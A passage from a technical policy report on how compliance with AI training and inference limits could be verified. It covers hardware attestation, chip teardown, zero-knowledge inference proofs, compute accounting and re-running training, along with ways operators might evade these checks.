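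Once somebody has designed and vetted the equipment, an ordinary network technician could do much of the installation. This includes fitting splitters, measuring the light that reaches each receiver, replacing transceivers, checking cables against the network map and testing that a bandwidth limit holds. Even on Cankaya's generous assumptions, the example site would have fewer than a hundred fibers to tap at the edge, which would take a week or two. It would have about 100,000 between the racks, which would take ten technicians most of a year at ten minutes per fiber.

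The technician could also replace a broken tap, and would have to do it quickly. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs can earn $100,000 a day, so operators will not tolerate taps that fail more often than the network itself.

The assignments below are estimates.

| Task | Design the method | Vet the equipment | Carry it out | Judge an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record current at single chips | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
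| Record the permitted work for comparison | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Technical professional, with a rare specialist checking the software | Rare specialist |
| Meter the rhythm of a hall's power | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional |
| Tap cables at the building's edge | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
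| Tap optical cables between racks | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
| Tap copper links | Rare specialist at the manufacturer | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
| Limit bandwidth | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional |
| Wipe memory | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |

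Few people currently work on designing and vetting these sensors and taps. About 40 people attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. A one-day meeting in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, but it covered cryptographic proofs and re-running computations as well as sensors.

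## Relying on the chip's own reports and on cryptographic proofs

Power sensors and network taps only let a verifier infer from outside what a chip is doing. A report from the chip itself could be much more exact, because every instruction and every piece of data passes through it. In a method called attestation, the chip digitally signs a statement about what it is or what software it has run. Anyone can check the signature, but establishing that the chip can be trusted is far harder, because the operator owns it and may be allied with its manufacturer.

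### From start-up to signature

Baker and colleagues outline how chips could sign a record of every job. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a private key in the chip, as for a ping-based location check, and the verifier gets the matching public key.
2. When the chip powers up, a small permanent program checks that the next piece of start-up software has an approved signature before running it. That piece checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call this secure boot.
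3. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the model and the data are.
4. The approved system software compares this declaration with what the chip does, and records hashes of the code, data and results.
5. The chip signs the record together with a new random number from the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old record as a new one.
6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of permitted software and models.

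The last step takes a laptop a fraction of a second, and a general inspector could do it. Step 4 is an open research problem. An operator could disguise a model's parameters as harmless data, so the software would have to recognize training from how the code is built and how data moves between chips.

An operator could also hand over 411 honest records and delete the one that shows a secret training run. To prevent this, the chip could keep a count of its records that only goes up. If the count is 412, the verifier asks for the missing record. The records could also state how long each job took. If a chip ran for 720 hours in November and its records cover only 650, the operator has to explain the other 70.

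A stricter option is to make chips slow down unless the verifier regularly confirms receiving their records. Chips at hidden sites would slow down too, because they would get no confirmations. But the verifier could also use this power to cripple a rival's chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step, or letting the verifier see license requests without being able to refuse them.

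Parts of this already exist. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted so that the computer's owner can't read it, and uses attestation to show which program is handling the data. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built versions for AI chips or announced plans to. A verifier could use this technology to test a secret model without seeing the model, and without the operator seeing the tests. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

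Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a commercial use in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read customers' data. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a security chip in that design measures each stage of start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match.

These systems were still a poor fit for frontier models in May 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that they typically can't handle large-scale training, or inference with models that take up several terabytes of memory.

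### Why a valid signature may not be enough

A valid signature on a record shows only that the signer had the key. The manufacturer might have kept a copy, or an attacker might have extracted the key from the chip. A flaw in the start-up software could also let a forbidden program run under an approved name.

The manufacturer's copy is especially problematic between rival states. China would have to trust Nvidia about chips in American data centers, and the United States would have to trust Huawei about chips in Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the authority to approve software from the manufacturer to the verifier. The verifier would still rely on the manufacturer's hardware.

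They describe the security record of such hardware as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot. In 2024, 55 vulnerabilities came to light in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Some products have improved, though. Publicly known ways to bypass secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years.

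In two of Baker and colleagues' interviews, academics who study hardware security suggested that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no program that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programs rarely offered more than $100,000, and a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could easily pay more.

Physical access to the chips adds to the problem. As noze points out, Nvidia's own white paper on confidential computing for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the feature's protections. A cloud customer who trusts the data center's guards may accept that, but under a treaty the possible attacker employs the guards and has the chips for years. The AViD workshop's summary concludes that attestation from a data center under an adversary's control is probably insufficient on its own, and that chips would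 need enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering.

Software updates can fix some weaknesses, but usually not flaws in the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the chips at the example site would cost $3 billion.

### Taking a chip apart

To trust a chip's reports without trusting its maker, the verifier needs to check that the chip matches its published design and that the design is sound. Both checks require laboratory work on sample chips.

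| Task | Equipment | People | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the design | Complete design files, software for proving how a circuit behaves | Chip designers, security researchers | Changes made at the factory |
| Remove layers and image them | Polishing and etching tools, electron microscopes | Failure-analysis engineers | Changes made only to other chips |
| Compare the images with the design | Circuit-extraction software, a large computer cluster | Reverse-engineering specialists | A hidden function that was already in the design |
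| Attack a working chip | Hardware-security laboratory | Chip-security researchers | Any weakness the testers don't think of |

Chip companies already take chips apart to find out why they failed, and experts do it to gather evidence for patent lawsuits, so the laboratories and basic methods exist. But those jobs usually concern one fault or one circuit, and certifying that a whole AI chip contains nothing extra is a much larger job.

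A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features only nanometers wide. If we assume a microscope records one point every 5 nanometers, at 20 million points a second, then imaging one layer of an 8-square-centimeter chip (3.2 × 10^13 points) would take about 18 days. A hundred layers would take five years, not counting the time needed to remove each layer. The upper layers have coarser wiring, though, and would need less detail.

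Baker and colleagues suggest that the laboratory work in parallel by stripping each of 100 copies of the chip down to a different layer and using instruments with many electron beams. Some machines that make the patterns for chip production already have 260,000 beams. At $30,000 per chip, 100 copies would cost $3 million.

Using a different copy of the chip for each layer works only if the copies are identical. If someone added a hidden function to 1% of the chips, the laboratory would probably image the altered layer on a normal chip and miss the change. To have a 95% chance of finding an altered chip, the laboratory would have to image 299 complete chips, by the same sampling formula as for swapped chips. That would destroy about $9 million worth of chips and take one microscope about 1,500 years.

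Imaging only the part of the chip that handles security would be far quicker. If that part covered one square millimeter, a microscope could image all its layers in 56 hours, or 299 chips in about two years. However, Baker and colleagues point out that Nvidia's GPUs have no separate area for security and leave it to a processor that also does other jobs. A narrow scan would also miss changes elsewhere on the chip.

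The laboratory then has to reconstruct the circuit from the images and compare it with the design, which Baker and colleagues list as another unsolved research problem. An alternative is to re-run the programs that turned the designers' code into a physical layout, but they can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design and may not produce the same layout twice.

Even a perfect match would not rule out a back door put in by the designers themselves. Looking for one requires reading some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm companies less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of this material.

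Checking the system software is more manageable. A hypervisor, the layer that keeps programs on a computer apart, can be as small as tens of thousands of lines of code. By comparison, Linux has millions of lines, and researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that an extensively audited hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses.

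A verifier could avoid some of the laboratory work by supervising the chips' manufacture, or by putting the security functions in a separate, simpler device next to the AI chip. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on such devices, about the price of 137 H100s.

### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's hardware, because a wrong result should fail the check no matter which chip produced it.

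Running a model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a matrix multiplication can be checked without repeating it. Suppose an operator says that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. A checker can instead choose a random column of n numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only 3n². For n = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If C is wrong and each number in r is chosen at random from a million values, the chance that the two sides match is at most one in a million.

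This check requires seeing A, which could be a model's secret parameters. Zero-knowledge systems also use random checks, but on numbers that the operator has committed to and keeps hidden. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described generating a proof of language-model inference as thousands of times slower than running the inference.

### FlashProve

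In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The system proves that a particular reply came from a particular model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development.

The model's provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the provider to one set of parameters. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), this step takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, a GPU then produces a proof that the committed model generated the reply. The proof doesn't reveal the parameters.

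Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. A single H100 produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, though the hardware may not have been comparable.

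Proving a reply still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it with ordinary software on eight H100s, averaged across the test runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words, which rules out long documents and most work by AI agents.

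The system itself could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's model Claude helped to build it, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote computer-checked proofs of the main security guarantees. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the technical paper, the computer-checked version and the running code all match, so a specialist has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the cryptographic proofs has not been formally checked. A bug there shouldn't make a false proof pass, because a separate program checks the proofs, but it could leak the secrets that a proof is meant to hide.

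### Proving a small sample

Proving every reply would be impractical at an overhead of 70 to 95 times, but a verifier can ask for proofs of a few replies, chosen at random after the operator has sent them. Cankaya proposes drawing these samples from records the operator has already committed to. The hashes from network taps at the building's edge could provide that commitment.

If an operator secretly used an undeclared model for 1% of its replies, proofs of 299 random replies would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false reply. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could produce 299 proofs of the maximum length in about 46 minutes, and an ordinary computer could check them in under an hour and a half. If only one reply in a million were false, the verifier would need about 3 million proofs for the same chance. A hundred H100s, or 0.1% of the example site, could produce them in just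 over three days.

At this scale the overhead hardly matters. For a large violation, sampling might make even much slower proof systems practical, but only if the conversations are short. A system that needs a million times as much compute as inference could prove one token in a billion with 0.1% of a site's compute. But each token depends on all the text before it, so proving one token in a conversation of 10,000 tokens means proving the processing of all 10,000. With the same compute, the rate drops to one token in 10 trillion.

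Sampling doesn't help if the proof system has a flaw that lets false proofs through, because an operator who knew of the flaw could pass every check. Researchers have found proof systems used in other fields that failed to check every step of a calculation.

Privacy is also a problem. FlashProve is designed for the user to check, and the user already knows the prompt and the reply. A foreign government wouldn't know them, so it would have to read a sample of people's conversations unless the proof could be made to work with hashes of the text.

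Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature, and for now prefers to examine the records on isolated computers. That seems reasonable given the 1,024-token limit, although FlashProve has made the amount of computation the proofs need a much weaker objection than it was at the start of 2026.

### Who could do these checks

The assignments below are estimates.

| Task | Design the method | Vet the equipment | Carry it out | Judge an anomaly |
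|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a chip's signed record | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | General inspector | Rare specialist |
| Take apart and image a sample chip | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
| Compare the images with the design | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Rare specialist |
| Test a chip's resistance to attack | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist or intelligence service | Rare specialist |
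| Produce and check proofs of sampled replies | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |

The general inspector in the first row can do the job only after the specialists have done theirs on the same model of chip. The specialists would have to start again with each new generation of chips. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific research problems were getting little or no attention.

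### What a proof leaves unchecked

According to Razzaq, one use Anthropic has in mind is letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. A proof can confirm this only for the replies it covers. It reveals nothing about chips the operator never declared, or about what declared chips do the rest of the time. The example site could serve all its customers honestly with 92,100 chips and train a secret model on the other 7,900, and every proof would pass.

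The verifier therefore also has to estimate how much chip time the declared replies should have taken. This is hard because generating text often leaves more than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused while the chip waits for data from memory. An operator might be able to use the spare capacity for other work.

Proofs also don't show what happens to the model's replies. An operator could use them for reinforcement learning at a hidden site, even if the declared chips ran only inference. A commitment to a set of parameters doesn't show how the operator produced them, so a model from a forbidden training run would pass as easily as a permitted one, unless the verifier accepted only models it had approved beforehand.

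Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most technical and political effort into checking that chips run only permitted models. These checks suit a complete halt to training. A rule that allows some training, such as a FLOP cap, requires verifying the training itself, which Lui considers arguably the harder technical task. According to the AViD workshop's summary, groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of compute used in training.

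## Checking declared training runs

Until a cryptographic proof can cover a whole training run, a verifier has to start from the operator's declaration to work out how much computation the run used. The number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it trained on are enough for a first check.

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which adds another four FLOP:

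training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count here. Suppose the operator of the example site declares that in 90 days it trained a model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That run would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about half the example cap of 10^26. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers above 10^25 FLOP, and the declared run is nearly five times that threshold.

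At 40% of its rated speed, the site delivers about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The declared run accounts for about 15% of that capacity. The other 85% would be enough for two and a half forbidden runs, and the operator has to show that it went to inference, experiments, repairs and idle time.

In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks it. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The example site has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million, so the operator has to explain at least 92% of the chip-hours convincingly.

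This method fails if the cap is much lower. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a proposal from the research institute MIRI to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10^22. The example site could do 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and 79 of its chips could do it in a year. A register of 100,000 chips is unlikely to be accurate to within 79, so it could miss enough chips to reach the cap.

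### What the arithmetic can miss

The 40% utilization figure is hard to check. If the operator claims all its work runs at 30% of the chips' rated speed when it runs at 40%, the work takes three quarters of the declared time. The site could use the remaining quarter to break the cap in 116 days. A utilization of 30% wouldn't look strange for a new model on new chips. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilization for a given job as an open research problem.

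The factor of six isn't fixed either. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them later, which raises compute to about eight FLOP per parameter per token. The declared run would then perform 6.4 × 10^25 operations, a third more than the formula gives, so negotiators have to specify in an agreement whether the recalculation counts.

Reinforcement learning is harder to count because most of its compute goes to inference. Suppose the operator has its finished model generate 100 trillion tokens of attempts at math and programming problems, then trains it on the best tenth. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, so the attempts use 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^14, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training on 10 trillion of the tokens uses another 1.2 × 10^25. If the attempts count as training, the model's total, including the original run, is 10^26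 FLOP, exactly the cap. If only the parameter updates count, the total is 6 × 10^25.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can make a run look harmless. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens from a stronger model takes only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of the declared run, yet the smaller model may gain much of the stronger model's ability. The register would list the compute used to generate those tokens as inference, perhaps for a customer.

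An operator can also split a run, for example by declaring two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with the second starting from the parameters the first produced. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, studied this kind of evasion and ways for cloud providers to detect it. But each provider sees only its own customers. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out one large run together, so the verifier has to add up the work of many sites, including small ones.

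Developers could also hide a run among the many small tests they run of new algorithms and data. A run of 10^26 FLOP could be disguised as about 7,000 jobs of 10,000 chip-hours each. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors pick out the jobs that use the most compute and audit whether they are research on making AI more capable. That would save a lot of work, but it would miss a run split up this way. A better clue than a job's size is that each job has to load the parameters the previous one saved.

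OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A verifier could measure this on the finished model without counting chip-hours. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good but worse than other options, because developers can game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text very badly. Pachocki also acknowledges that the measure misses advances made after pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text), which include those from reinforcement learning.

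### Running part of the work again

Re-execution checks the declaration itself. The verifier takes a sample of the declared work, runs it again and sees whether it gives the declared result. For a training run, it would go roughly like this:

1. Before training, the operator gives the verifier hashes of its code and of its data in the order the model will see it. Both sides contribute to a random number that generates the starting parameters.
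2. During training, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model and everything needed to continue training it. It sends the verifier a hash of each one.
3. After training, the verifier picks random segments between neighboring checkpoints.
4. The operator loads the checkpoint, code and data for each segment into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the verifier, or both sides, have secured.
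5. The cluster checks the material against the hashes, repeats the segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The random starting parameters matter because an operator could otherwise begin with a model it had already trained in secret. Hashes of traffic captured by network taps can show that the operator didn't invent the whole record afterward.

Saving checkpoints more often takes more storage but shortens the segments between them, so checking each one means repeating less training. Suppose the declared run has a million steps of 40 million tokens each, and a checkpoint takes up 15 terabytes. If 5% of all segments are false, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of catching the operator, by the same formula as for swapped chips.

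| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for the whole run | Share of the run to repeat | Time on 1,000 trusted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 petabytes | 5.9% | 82 days |
| 100 | 150 petabytes | 0.59% | 8 days |
| 10 | 1,500 petabytes | 0.059% | 20 hours |

The middle row looks reasonable. A thousand trusted chips would be 1% of the site and cost about $30 million at $30,000 each.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that divides the work into smaller pieces. It groups the model's layers into blocks and records the data passing between them. The verifier can then check one block over a few steps without repeating the rest, but this requires recording more data. AFTUNE is intended for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose).

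Random sampling is unlikely to catch a single large falsification. An operator could train a stronger model in secret and paste its parameters into the declared record at step 600,000. Only one of 10,000 segments would be false, and a sample of 59 would include it 0.6% of the time. But the paste would cause a sudden jump in the parameters. Measuring the distance between neighboring checkpoints takes far less compute than repeating the training, so the verifier can check every pair and always re-run the segments with the largest jumps. A careful operator would then try to spread the jump over many segments, but random sampling would be more likely to catch that.

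### Small numerical differences

Two runs of the same program often give slightly different results, even when nobody cheats. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order of addition can change the total. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, and each training step builds on the previous step's slightly different result.

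Developers can remove the differences by fixing the order of the calculations or by logging how the chips rounded. The results can then match exactly, so a single wrong digit reveals cheating. *OVIG* (2026) argues that this is hard to deploy in highly optimized training because it can raise costs or change the operator's normal training process. The added cost may not be prohibitive, though, since Thinking Machines, an AI company, reportedly puts it at about 5%. Exact matching is even harder if the trusted cluster uses a different kind of chip from the data center.

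OVIG is designed to tolerate the differences that arise when training is repeated on other hardware. It reruns a piece of the training and compares the gradients, the lists of changes that a batch of data would make to the model. Tests of honest runs set the boundary for an acceptable difference. This fits the way developers train, but a developer could still cheat within the boundary, and someone has to decide how wide it should be.

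Verifiers need to check inference with the same care. If honest re-runs differ in 1% of tokens, an operator might try to answer 1% of requests with a secret model. A verifier who looks only at the overall error rate would miss this. Checking each reply separately would probably catch it, because nearly every substituted reply would differ in far more than 1% of its tokens.

### Whose computers to trust

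A verifier-controlled cluster can examine the operator's program directly, but the operator fears this access. Giving the cluster a very slow outside connection helps protect the model. At one kilobit a second, a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years to leak. The slow connection does less to protect a clever training method, because a page describing it would leak in 16 seconds.

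If the operator controls the cluster, its secrets are safe, but the verifier sees only hashes and cannot tell what the program does. Scher and Thiergart say a data center that both sides trust would be hard to achieve. Cankaya tries to avoid the need for one by separating the powerful computers that repeat the work from small, simple devices that compare hashes and release the verdict. Each side relies on devices it made itself, the devices check one another, and the room stays disconnected from the outside. Building the room is a separate task from collecting the evidence, and the traffic gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues leaves the method of re-running the work to others.

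A trusted cluster can also help with the utilization problem, because it measures how much time and electricity the declared work needs. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, this measurement lowers the upper limit on hidden work by about 70% compared with a power meter alone. The reduction reaches 95% under several further assumptions, including one about the kind of work the operator is hiding. A state trying to cheat has no reason to respect those assumptions, so the 70% figure is more useful, though it also depends on assumptions.

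An operator could also hand over a deliberately slow version of its program. If the version it used gives the same results in three quarters of the time, every segment still matches, and a quarter of the declared chip-hours are free for something else. Detecting this requires an engineer who can judge how fast the program should have been.

### Can an operator forge a training record?

A proof-of-learning is a record of checkpoints and data that others can use to re-run the training. Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief who copied the finished model would have no checkpoints to show, and the researchers expected that faking them would take as much computation as training the model.

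In 2023, Fang and colleagues described ways to forge a training record with a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. They concluded that nobody can prove a check of such records secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

The operator under a treaty could use the thief's trick for a different purpose. If it can forge the record of a permitted run with a tenth of the compute the run would really take, it can use the other nine tenths of the declared chip-hours for a secret run. At the example site, forging the record of the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP run this way would free 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly half the compute needed to break the cap.

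Some defenses seem promising, such as making the forger commit to data and starting parameters in advance, and recording hashes during training, which leaves less time to invent a history. But Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an unsolved problem. *OVIG* and *Trusting What You Cannot See* both deal with a customer who doubts a company's work, whereas a state is a much more capable opponent with more to gain.

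Testing only the finished model shows little about how the operator trained it, though it would be easier. *OVIG* points out that a company could skip some of the work or make targeted changes without changing the model's overall performance.

### Limiting the size of each piece of work

In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed a way to tell inference from training without reading the operator's program. The operator first freezes its model and inference code and commits to them. It must then divide all the traffic in and out of its chips into pairs of inputs and outputs. Every pair has limits on the size of the input, the size of the output, and the amount of calculation used to get from input to output. The verifier picks pairs at random, and the operator must reproduce each output from the frozen model and that pair's input alone, within the limits.

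Ordinary inference fits easily within the limits. Even a very long request of a million tokens is only about two megabytes of data. Training on a trillion tokens, a small run by current standards, needs a million times as much input and far more computation.

The operator could cut its training into steps as small as a request. But each step needs the results of the one before, which would have to count as input because they aren't part of the frozen model. For a model with a few trillion parameters, these results take up 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times the size of the million-token request. An operator trying to cheat could compress them, but would have to shrink them by a factor of millions to match the size of that request.

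This approach is appealing for a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, where accounting for leftover chip-hours is hopeless. However, its limits on data and calculation must be high enough for legitimate work such as long AI agent tasks and video generation, which need more of both than a chat does. Each increase in the limits also leaves more room for training. Because the method is designed to rule out training, it is of little use where an agreement permits some training.

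### Auditing how a company uses its compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly report what share of their compute goes into making AI more capable, and then reduce that share. This is the most detailed audit proposal so far, but it sets no limit on single training runs. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves AI drives very fast progress.

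The company would log every job in GPU-hours. For a research job, the log would include the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would include the model, the number of tokens and, to help detect distillation and reinforcement learning, whether anyone later used the output for training. The company wouldn't have transcripts for customers who have paid it not to keep their data, so those jobs would be harder to classify.

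AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. Dean and Larsen admit that this distinction has no precise definition and many edge cases. A safety experiment that also improves the model counts as capabilities work under their rule. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a single unit and estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

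In the paper's example, capabilities research takes up 64% of compute, serving customers 19% and idle chips 7%. The idle share deserves an auditor's attention because at the example site it would be 7,000 chips, close to the 7,900 that the year-long secret run needs.

The company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had labeled as not capabilities research. If a tenth of all the projects with that label, weighted by compute, were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time, though a reader might not recognize it from the description. An outside auditor would check the whole report.

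Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong incentives to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with those incentives. The figure comes from their analysis of possible attacks, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

If the 6% is a share of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be at 21%, well over the limit. At the example site, 6% is 6,000 chips, which would take about 16 months to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A company with five such sites could hide 30,000 chips within the same margin and exceed the cap in 96 days. An error that is tolerable when the limit is meant to slow a company's research could be much too large for enforcing a FLOP cap.

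The audit also has to rule out hidden compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan short of switching off the chips requires both this and an accurate account of the compute the auditors can see. For example, if a company must wait before using a new model internally, the auditor has to confirm that none of the company's chips are running the model early. Amodei's proposed waiting period would need a similar check.

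### How far the comparison with a financial audit goes

Dean and Larsen's scheme borrows heavily from financial auditing. The company keeps the records, its executives are responsible for the totals, and an outsider checks a sample. Dean and Larsen want the reports included in a company's safety framework under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in its financial disclosures, where a false statement could bring real liability. They expect that risk to make chief executives and boards check the company's figures much more carefully.

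If a company owns its chips, no bank or customer has a record of how many hours they ran that an auditor could compare with the company's own. The auditor has to rely on the electricity bill, the sensors and taps, and whatever the staff will say. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills can confirm how many hours it used, but not what it used them for.

The categories are also much less settled than those in financial accounting. Accountants have spent generations writing rules on when a sale becomes revenue, but there are no comparable rules for when a safety experiment becomes capabilities research or how much of a failed training run to count, so two honest auditors could easily disagree by more than 6%.

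A company can correct a false profit figure a year later, but a forbidden model will still exist when the auditor finds the mistake. This is a good reason to collect training reports every two weeks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels to make clear what a given audit can and cannot establish. It also calls for oversight of auditors and clear liability rules. Both would matter here, because an auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason not to examine the idle chips closely.

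Cankaya doubts that compute totals are enough for verification between rival states. A correct figure for training FLOP, or for the split between training and inference, reveals little about secret development or about what a model is used for. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each pass through a model. Such a system would have to screen millions of jobs a day, so software would do nearly all of the screening.

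### Verify inference only, or limited training too?

Verifying inference is easier than verifying training because each reply is a small, separate piece of work. The verifier can approve a list of models in advance and check that replies came from them, either by rerunning a sample or by using proofs like Anthropic's. The verifier doesn't have to judge whether an experiment is dangerous, because any experiment that trains a model is forbidden.

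*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers several such measures, including re-running outputs so thoroughly that an operator could smuggle out less than 0.01% as hidden data. It estimates that any one of them would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. Developers might get around them in a year or more, or sooner if AI speeds up the research. The author thinks a year could be enough, since governments could use that time to develop stronger measures.

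Verifying limited training is harder in almost every way described above. The verifier has to measure the FLOP, decide what counts toward the limit, follow a model from one run to the next and judge whether the experiments are what they seem. But an agreement that permits limited training could allow work on small models, medical research or safety to continue.

*AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would start with inference and add verified training later. Lui sees growing interest in the first step among researchers and considers it useful, but warns against relying on it alone. Lui isn't arguing for a rush into training verification. The warning is reasonable because governments that would accept a limit but not a complete halt may end up with neither if the only working tools are for a halt.

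Much of the discussion among politicians and companies in 2026 was about a slowdown. Dean and Larsen's cap, for example, would leave 15% of compute for capabilities research. Inference-only tools can verify such a plan only for the compute that a company sets aside for serving customers, but that share could be large. If four fifths of a company's chips only ever ran approved models, the difficult checks would have to cover just the remaining fifth.

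Lifland argues that if an agreement delays only large training runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms in small experiments. When the large runs resume, the accumulated improvements would all take effect at once, and others might have stolen them in the meantime. Preventing this would require limiting experiments too, but auditors find experiments the hardest to classify. A complete halt would avoid the classification problem only if the verifier could also detect small experiments.

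Neither set of tools is ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then allow the data centers to restart. On that view, checks that a data center is running only inference should come first, because they would allow the services most customers pay for to resume.

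### Which tasks need people who have run large trainings

An accountant can multiply parameters by tokens, add up chip-hours, and compare the register with cloud bills. Once the trusted cluster exists, a data-center engineer can load a checkpoint and start the re-run.

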